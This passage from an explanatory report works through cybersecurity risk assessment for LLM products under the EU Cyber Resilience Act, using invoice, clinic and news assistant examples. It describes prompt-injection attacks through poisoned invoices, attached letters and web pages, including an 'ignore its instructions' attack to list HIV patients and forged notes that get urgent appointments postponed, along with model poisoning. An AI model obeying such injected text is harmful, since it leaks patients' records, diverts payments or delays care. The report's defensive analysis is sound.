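A provider that licenses a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't check for poisoning in this way. The CRA has a separate duty, called due diligence, for bought-in components. The European Commission explained in its March draft that the manufacturer uses the risk assessment of the whole product to work out what each component must provide. The manufacturer then verifies that the component provides it, with more effort where the risk is greater. The evidence can be the supplier's specifications, security documents or certificates, and the manufacturer can run its own tests where appropriate.

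For the model in the invoice assistant, the list might look like this:

| What the product needs | How the provider can check |
|---|---|
| The weights are the ones the supplier released | Verify the digital signature at each installation |
| Hidden instructions succeed in no more than 2% of attempts | Test the model with poisoned invoices |
| The supplier gives notice of flaws and new versions | Put it in the contract and look at the supplier's past notices |
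| Nobody has poisoned the model | Ask how the supplier screened its data; no test can settle it |

The provider can't fully verify the last item. The signature shows only that nobody changed the weights after the supplier signed them. The product therefore has to be safe even if the supplier is wrong about that item, which is another reason for ordinary code to block payments to unconfirmed accounts.

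Due diligence continues after the purchase. If the provider finds a vulnerability in the model itself, Article 13(6) of the CRA requires it to tell the model's maker and share any software fix it has developed. It doesn't have to report problems that exist only because of how it combined the model with other code. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance also excuses manufacturers from reporting a vulnerability if they can confirm that the model's maker already knows about it. Every model maker knows that hidden instructions sometimes work, but it may not know about a particular phrase that works nearly every time.

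### When a supplier changes a hosted model

A provider that has downloaded a model can keep the same version for years. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it overnight, and the provider's test results then apply to a model that its customers no longer use.

Improving one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example from a hospital. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it on a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the maker of the alarm system tested it with the old risk scores, so the alarms may now work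 less well even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

In its March draft, the European Commission said manufacturers should treat a ready-made hosted service much like a bought-in component. If the supplier makes a major change, the manufacturer may need to revise its risk assessment, strengthen its own controls or find another supplier. The Commission encouraged manufacturers to make sure suppliers keep them informed, and suggested putting security guarantees in the contract.

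A small company may struggle to get such terms from a large model supplier, but the US government has more bargaining power. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of the rules for cloud services that federal agencies use, lets suppliers choose how to notify customers about significant changes but requires them to document the method where customers can easily find it.

A provider without such an agreement can ask for a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and watch for changes itself. Suppose the provider sends the model 200 poisoned invoices every night, of which 2% normally succeed, and investigates whenever ten or more succeed. If the attempts are independent, it will have about three false alarms a year. If a silent change raises the success rate to 6%, the provider has a 77% chance of noticing on the first night and about a 95% chance of noticing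 within two nights. A rise to 3% would take about 12 nights to notice on average.

### What should trigger a reassessment

Most events affect only part of the assessment, so the provider rarely has to redo all of it. When somebody publishes a new attack, such as a way to hide instructions in a company logo, the provider should test it on the product and revise its estimate of how likely the attack is to succeed. The number of attempts may not change until criminals have a tool that makes the attack easy.

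Incidents and blocked attacks, such as a poisoned invoice that the filter catches, both help the provider estimate how often attackers try. Incidents also provide evidence about the control that failed. If the provider expected fraudsters to target 100 customers a year, or about eight a month, but counts 30 in June, the yearly figure may be closer to 360. The expected loss would then be 3.6 times as high if nothing else has changed.

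New tools and permissions mainly affect the impact, and the provider has to review them together with the existing ones because some combinations are dangerous. When the model version changes, the provider needs to repeat the attack tests and check what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. New uses are harder to notice because customers don't announce them. The provider might learn from a support request that some offices have started paying salaries through the invoice assistant. A diverted payment could then cost an employee a month's wages, and an intruder could read everyone's pay.

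The provider can write down the triggers next to the assumptions they would overturn. The risk register's entry for hidden text could require a review if more than 15 customers receive such invoices in a month, or if any customer starts paying more than €1 million a month through the assistant. A yearly review is still necessary because attacks also get cheaper gradually, without a single event to trigger a review.

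### When an update makes a new product

A change made after sale is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the CRA's essential requirements or alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed. The modified product counts as new, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate its compliance again, though it can reuse tests and documents for the parts that the change doesn't affect.

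Under the Commission's guidance, whether a software update is a substantial modification depends mainly on whether it creates or increases a risk that the original assessment did not cover. The March draft suggested considering whether the update opens a new route for threats, enables a new kind of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known one. The size of the update doesn't matter. In one of the draft's examples, a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the device is a substantial modification because the manufacturer had not assessed the risk of their theft. Adding group chat to a messaging app is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer assessed that feature and its risks before the first release.

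Security updates do not usually count as substantial modifications, because they reduce risk. But the draft describes one that does count, in which the maker of an encryption program fixes a vulnerability by uploading users' files to its own servers and encrypting them there. The final text, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach.

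Suppose the provider sells the invoice assistant as an installed program and fine-tunes its model on newer invoices from the same customers. The intended purpose stays the same, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's resistance to hidden instructions. If the original assessment covered regular fine-tuning, with checks on the data and a 2% limit on successful attacks, a version that meets those conditions is probably a routine update. If 6% of attacks succeed against the new version, the likelihood is higher than the provider assessed. The provider then has to either repair the model before release or add other protection, in which case it probably has to repeat the compliance check.

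The AI Act's guidelines on general-purpose models use a different threshold. A change to a model generally counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. According to the same blog, much smaller fine-tuning runs have materially changed a model's abilities. Computing power is easy to measure, but the CRA's risk-based test is better suited to security because training on a few hundred poisoned examples takes hardly any computing power.

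Replacing the model is more likely to count as a substantial modification than fine-tuning it, particularly if the new model has extra abilities. For example, if the old model read only text and the new one also reads images, an attacker can hide instructions in a logo. The replacement need not count as substantial if the provider assessed that possibility beforehand and the protections still work. Moving the model from the customer's computer to a rented server would probably be substantial, for the same reason as in the encryption example.

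Under the March draft, however, a supplier's decision to replace a hosted model is not a substantial modification of the product, because the service is not under the manufacturer's responsibility. This makes sense, since the manufacturer can't check a change before release if nobody tells it about the change. But the manufacturer should still run the same tests as it would for its own changes, because customers face the same risk whoever made the change.

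Connecting a new tool is often the clearest case of a substantial modification. If the assistant gains access to the office mailbox, attackers have a new route into the system and can steal or send messages. That change is almost certainly substantial unless the provider has already assessed the connection and built safeguards for it. The March draft gives the example of a factory monitoring system that ships with its automatic controls switched off. Turning them on later is routine because the manufacturer had already assessed them and planned an override for the operator.

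Providers therefore have a reason to put every feature they might want into the first assessment. The Commission's wording limits this somewhat, since the manufacturer must have assessed and dealt with the specific risks, and its assumptions must still be valid. If a provider assesses mailbox access in 2027 but doesn't turn the feature on until 2030, the assessment may no longer be reliable.

The AI Act's test for high-risk systems has a similar structure, and CERRE notes that it gives providers the same strategic choice about how broad to make the original assessment. The test works less well for general-purpose assistants that are not high-risk, because they have no initial compliance check to compare a new tool or ability with.

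Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates makes hidden instructions 10% more likely to succeed, a 2% success rate rises to 5.2%, even though no single update looks important. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial one, but warns that this would add to providers' work. Providers can do much of this checking themselves by comparing each version with both the previous one and the one they originally assessed.

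The CRA's main requirements apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026) had worried that a single security update could bring the whole product under the law. Under the final guidance, only the modified part has to comply. This removes a reason to leave old products unpatched, but customers may end up with a secure new feature in an old program that nobody has assessed.

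### Support, testing and reporting

The CRA requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The period should be longer if people will probably use the product for longer. The March draft warned against treating five years as the default. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. A substantial modification requires the manufacturer to reconsider the period, but doesn't automatically restart it.

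Suppliers of hosted models often retire a version within a year or two, so the provider should expect to replace the model several times during the five years of support. The provider can limit repairs to the newest version of its software if customers can upgrade free of charge and without additional costs. Under the March draft, buying new hardware counted as an additional cost, but routine testing by the customer didn't. If the next version of the installed invoice assistant needs a more powerful computer to run its model, the provider may therefore have to keep repairing the old version as well.

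Manufacturers also have to test their products regularly during the support period. Orrick explains that they must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for new tests, rather than only repeat the same ones. How often they test should depend on the product's risk. The nightly batch of 200 poisoned invoices would reveal a change in the model, but not a new attack that works on the unchanged model. The provider needs to add new attacks to the batch and occasionally hire people to invent some.

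The CRA's reporting deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has occurred. The European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment, which the manufacturer must begin immediately. Suppose a customer phones at 9:00 on a Monday because a supplier hasn't received its money. By 15:00, the manufacturer has found hidden text in the invoice and confirmed that the installed assistant followed it. The 24-hour early warning is due by 15:00 on Tuesday, and the 72-hour notification by 15:00 on Thursday. If a fix is ready the following Monday, the final report on the vulnerability is due two weeks later.

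The provider should record when it became aware of an exploited vulnerability. ENISA's reporting platform opened in September without a field for this, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so an inspector would have to rely on the provider's own records.

If thieves exploit a flaw in the licensed model through another company's product, the provider of the invoice assistant doesn't have to report it. Addleshaw Goddard says the reporting duty applies only if someone has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. The provider still has to deal with the vulnerability, and the attack on the other company is a good reason to revise its risk estimate.

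### Withdrawal

After support ends, there is still a duty to report exploited vulnerabilities but no longer a duty to repair them. Customers may keep using the installed program for years, and every vulnerability found after the last update stays unrepaired. The likelihood of an attack therefore rises, while its impact stays the same as long as the assistant can make payments.

Other copies remain with the provider and its suppliers. Backups may contain the model's weights, and the training invoices may still be on a contractor's server. An attacker who gets the fine-tuned model can try to extract customers' bank details from it even if the provider has deleted the invoices. The assistant's access tokens may still open bank connections. If the provider stops paying for the web address the program fetches updates from, a stranger can register it and offer their own update.

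Before closing the product down, the provider should cancel the tokens, find and delete the copies it no longer needs, and protect any it has to keep. It should keep the web address for as long as installed programs contact it. RAND places decommissioning in the design phase as well as in operation, and some of these measures have to be designed in from the start. For example, bank tokens that expire after 90 days will stop working even if the provider goes bankrupt and nobody is left to cancel them.

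### The burden on small firms

A full assessment takes time that small firms may not have. If one takes 80 hours and the provider releases an update every two weeks, repeating it for every update would take 2,080 hours a year, a full-time job for one person. Smaller firms already struggle with the risk assessment and the list of software components, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. CERRE is concerned that if too many updates count as substantial, providers may put off improving their products to avoid the compliance work. That could leave customers with older and weaker models.

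For the invoice assistant, a single assessment at the time of sale would soon be out of date on the model, the permissions and the cost of an attack, and the provider would have no reason to review it until somebody lost money. A single assessment would be cheaper and more predictable, and it might be good enough for a product that never changes and that nobody attacks.

Between these extremes, the provider could spend an hour on each update checking whether the risk has changed, ten more hours on each of the six or so updates a year that change it, and 80 hours on a yearly review. That comes to 166 hours a year, about a month's work for one person. The recipe app would need far less time because it has few permissions and stores little data, so a small firm can reduce its future work by building a simpler product.

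These hours still burden a firm with four employees more than one with four thousand. But a supplier whose payment goes to a thief loses the same amount whatever the provider's size, so being small is a weak reason for a provider to let its assessment go out of date. It is a better reason for public help, such as shared collections of current attacks that small firms can run against their own products.

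## One product worked through with numbers

Suppose a provider sells clinics an assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up their records and books appointments. The product is invented, and every figure for it below is an assumption. Similar products are already on sale. *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026) describes an Amazon service whose AI agents manage appointments and prescription refills and connect to Epic, a widely used health records system.

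### What the assistant is for

The provider first writes down what the product does and what it can reach.

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answering patients' questions about their visits and booking appointments, without giving medical advice or deciding how urgent a case is |
| Users | 12,000 patients, who log in through an app, and ten receptionists |
| Assets | Patients' records and the appointment diary |
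| Permissions | Read any patient's record; book, move and cancel appointments; reply in the app |
| Outside text it reads | Patients' messages and the files they attach, such as letters from other hospitals |

The assistant can read any record because the provider gave it a single account for the whole records system, which was the easiest way to connect the two.

This assessment covers only the disclosure of records through prompt injection. Disclosure is one of three attacker goals that Nagaraja and Bahsi considered for their healthcare assistant. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives an example in which an attacker tells a model to ignore its instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. The attacker can type this instruction into the app from a stolen account, or hide it in a letter that an innocent patient attaches.

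### The first estimate

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hostile messages in a year | 2,000 |
| Chance that one of them discloses records | 0.1% |
| Records disclosed per success | 25 |
| Harm per record | €2,000 |

Each successful attack causes 25 × €2,000 = €50,000 of harm. The provider should expect 2,000 × 0.1% = 2 successes a year, for an annual loss of €100,000. The repeated-attempt formula gives the chance of at least one success in a year as 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%.

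The 0.1% success rate is half the 0.2% that Anthropic measured for single attempts on Opus 5. That seems reasonable for a similar model, since many people attacking a clinic will copy old attacks, but it would be far too low for a weak model in a badly designed product. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an application that used five small, cheap models to write medical reports. In the original design, 42% of the attacks placed in the text fields of a patient's file succeeded. Kearns wrote those attacks for that application, so they were probably much better than the average hostile message.

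Little evidence supports the estimate of 2,000 hostile messages. The provider could run the assistant in a few clinics and count them, but before the first sale it has to guess.

### A filter and a limit

The provider considers two measures. The first is a filter that checks each message and attachment before the model reads it. The provider assumes this cuts the success rate to 0.01%. It then expects 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years, and a loss of €10,000. The chance of at least one success in a year falls to 18%.

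A tenfold cut is optimistic for a filter alone. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a paper on monitoring medical language models, puts the detection rate of input filters at 60% to 80%, which would cut successful attacks by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The effect of broader sets of safeguards varies widely. Anthropic's first safeguards for its browser agent reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. With later safeguards, the rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

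The second measure uses ordinary code to limit the assistant's access in each session to the record of the patient who logged in. A successful attack then exposes one record instead of 25, so the harm per success falls to €2,000. The expected loss is 2 × €2,000 = €4,000 with this measure alone, and €400 when the filter is also used.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends the same kind of limit in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A patient may read only their own record, so an assistant reading that patient's message shouldn't be able to read anyone else's.

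Like the invoice assistant's payment limits, this limit has to be in ordinary code, not in the model's instructions, because the model can't leak another patient's record if the code never fetches it. *Permit* (2026) tested a small open model that relied on its prompt to restrict what each user could see. Under attacks such as a false claim to be an administrator, it leaked protected information at a rate of 14%. The paper's own method, which alters the model's internal calculations, cut the rate to 1%.

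Kearns's redesign of the medical application used this approach, giving each part of the system only the data and tools it needed. Of the 200 attacks Kearns ran on both versions, seven exposed patients' records in the original and none did in the new one. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before, and its input filter accounted for at most six of them. Kearns changed many things at once and didn't test the redesign against attackers who adapt, so the result is encouraging but doesn't give a reliable success rate for any single measure.

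### The requirements

The provider can now write requirements that a tester can check:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The records function returns only the record of the patient who is logged in. | Request 1,000 other records directly, without using the model. The function refuses them all. |
| The clinic's server decides whose record that is. | Change the patient number in the data that the phone sends. The result stays the same. |
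| A session contains no text from another patient's session. | Put an unusual phrase in one patient's session and try to retrieve it from another's. |
| With the filter on, fewer than 0.01% of hostile messages disclose a record. | Send 30,000 newly written hostile messages. None succeeds. |
| The software logs every refused lookup and every message that the filter blocks. | Compare the log with the tester's own list. |

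The second and third requirements address faults that Kearns found in the original medical application. The application built the model's prompt from data held on the user's side, so a user could replace the number of one hospital visit with that of another, which nearly always worked. It also reused a single conversation for all users, so one user could inject text to retrieve another patient's report.

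The filter test needs about 30,000 attempts, ten times as many as the invoice assistant needed for its limit of 0.1%. Testers should run it on a copy with invented patients and switch off the session limit, which would otherwise hide the filter's failures. They need varied messages because a filter can stop most hostile messages and still miss most of the ones that work. Kearns's filter rejected two of 20 attacks in text fields, both crude commands to override the model's instructions, but let through false instructions written like a doctor's notes.

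### When the attacks increase tenfold

Suppose that a year after release somebody publishes a tool for attacking clinic assistants, and hostile messages rise from 2,000 to 20,000 a year. If nothing else changes, the expected losses are:

| Measures | At 2,000 messages | At 20,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Filter only | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Session limit only | €4,000 | €40,000 |
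| Both | €400 | €4,000 |

With the filter alone, the expected loss is back at €100,000, where it was before the provider bought the filter. With both measures, it is €4,000.

Even with the limit, the expected loss rises tenfold, like every other figure in the table. But each successful attack still exposes only one record, however many attackers there are and however well they write. The filter's effect depends on what the attackers send. If the new tool also gets its messages past the filter, the expected loss is €1 million with the filter alone and €40,000 with both measures. With both, the provider could be wrong about the number of attackers and how well they write, and still lose less than it expected to lose with no protection and 2,000 messages.

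This works only if attackers can't choose the patient. If a session covered whichever patient the message named, an attacker with one working message could open 25 sessions and collect 25 records. Here the login determines the record, so collecting 25 records takes 25 stolen accounts or 25 patients who each attach a poisoned letter. An attacker who logs in as themselves gets only their own record, so €2,000 per success is probably too high for those attacks.

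The increase would show up in the log and should trigger a reassessment. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests to a tool can give early warning. Hundreds of refused lookups in a month would be a clear signal, even if no record had leaked.

Counting hostile messages may become harder. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, expects patients to send their own AI agents to book appointments and says health systems will have to block these agents or build their own. Messages from patients' agents may read like instructions to another machine, so a filter could mistake them for attacks. An agent that has picked up hidden text from a web page could also pass on a real attack without its owner knowing.

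### Which assumption changes the decision

To find out which guesses affect its choice, the provider needs to know what the measures cost. Assume that the filter costs €20,000 a year, including staff time for wrongly blocked messages, and that the session limit costs €15,000. At 2,000 hostile messages, the limit alone gives the lowest total of expected losses and costs, at €19,000, compared with €30,000 for the filter alone, €35,400 for both and €100,000 for no measures.

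The provider can then change one input at a time and see when that choice changes.

| Input | Assumption | The limit pays for itself above | Adding the filter to the limit pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages in a year | 2,000 | About 310 | About 11,100 |
| Success rate without the filter | 0.1% | 0.016% | 0.56% |
| Harm per record | €2,000 | About €310 | About €11,100 |
| Records per success without the limit | 25 | 4.75 | No effect |
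| Share of successes that the filter prevents | 90% | No effect | Never, even at 100% |

The limit is a safe purchase, because any one input would have to fall by about 80% or more before the limit cost more than it saved. The case for the filter depends on the first three inputs: messages, success rate and harm per record. These are multiplied together, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect on the expected loss, and the one the provider knows least about matters most.

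That is probably the number of hostile messages, since the provider can test the success rate and estimate the harm per record from past compensation and the cost of informing patients. At 20,000 messages, using both measures is cheapest, at €39,000 in total compared with €55,000 for the limit alone. At that volume, the filter would still pay for itself if it prevented only 60% of successful attacks, the low end of the published range.

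The estimate of records per success could be even further off. If an attacker could get the model to export all 12,000 records, one success would do €24 million of harm. Once the limit is in place, this estimate no longer affects the calculation, so the provider doesn't need an accurate one.

A provider can also make the wrong choice by considering the measures one at a time. If it buys the filter first, the expected loss falls to €10,000. Adding the limit would then cost €15,000 and reduce the expected loss by another €9,600, so the provider would reject the limit and keep the design that does worse when attacks increase. It should compare all four combinations before buying anything.

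The provider ships both the limit and the filter, although on cost alone it would start with the limit and leave out the filter. The CRA covers the product because patients install the app, and under it cost can't justify leaving a risk unaddressed. With the limit alone, attacks would still expose two patients' records a year, which an inspector could reasonably find too many for health records. Adding the filter would reduce this to one patient's records every five years, if it works as assumed.

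### What the euros leave out

The €2,000 per record is an average over patients whom disclosure would harm to very different degrees. Disclosure of a blood test is a nuisance for many people, but it could be fatal for a woman if it shows a violent former partner which clinic she attends and when. The session limit is much less useful in her case, because it prevents bulk theft and a former partner who knows her password wants only one record.

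An attack can also injure a patient without disclosing anything. Suppose an attacker forges a letter saying that a doctor has already looked into the patient's chest pain, and the assistant postpones an urgent appointment by six weeks. The attack stays within that patient's own record, so the limit doesn't apply. In Kearns's test, 35 attacks still worked after the redesign, and 32 of them changed a reported Covid-19 result. Attacks that put the false instruction in a text field succeeded almost as often after the redesign (73%) as before it (77%). The altered report looks normal, so staff may not notice the change.

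Counting successful injections is a poor guide to this kind of harm, because a model might obey an instruction to change its tone without hurting anyone, while a single wrong dose can kill. *MPIB* (2026), a set of medical prompt-injection tests, therefore scores both whether the model follows the attacker and whether its behaviour stays clinically safe. *What the model knows but does not say* cites *MPIB*'s finding that the two can differ substantially.

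Including such harm in the expected loss would give it little weight because it is rare. If one successful attack in 1,000 led to a death and the provider valued a life at €1 million, two successful attacks a year would add €2,000 to the expected loss, a tenth of the cost of the filter. The provider should instead rate safety separately, at the highest level, and require that the assistant can't move or cancel an appointment that staff have marked as urgent. A tester can check this by trying to move or cancel one directly through the booking function.

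### The same model in a news tool

Suppose another provider puts the same model in an app that summarises public news. The app has no accounts, stores nothing about its readers and can't send messages. Anyone who publishes a web page can try to manipulate it, so assume 20,000 hostile pages a year and the same 0.1% success rate. That gives 20 false summaries a year. If each does €100 of harm, the expected loss is €2,000 a year. The app has ten times as many successful attacks as the unprotected clinic assistant, but its expected loss is one fiftieth as large.

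| Requirement | In the news tool |
|---|---|
| Only the logged-in patient's record | Falls away, because there are no private records |
| The server decides whose record it is | Falls away, because nobody logs in |
| No text from another person's session | Falls away while the app stores nothing about readers |
| Urgent appointments stay where they are | Falls away, because the app can't book anything |
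| Success rate below 0.01% with a filter | Becomes looser, perhaps 1% |
| Log of blocked attacks | Stays, but records pages instead of patients' messages |
| Secure updates, a list of software components, regular tests and a contact address for reporting flaws | Stay |

Unlike the clinic assistant, the news tool also needs a link from each summary to the original article so that readers can check the summary. If the app becomes popular, the provider should reassess the €100 figure, because a false report that a bank has failed could do far more damage with a million readers than with a thousand.

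David C's rule is easy to follow here because the model reads text from strangers and needs only a stranger's privileges. A single new feature could change this. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes an October release that lets Epic's AI agents read information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications. If the news provider added a similar connection so that the app could send summaries from a reader's own mailbox, an attacker could use a hostile web page to try to reach the reader's private email. The provider would then need to estimate the harm again and set a limit in ordinary code, such as allowing the app to send messages but not read them.
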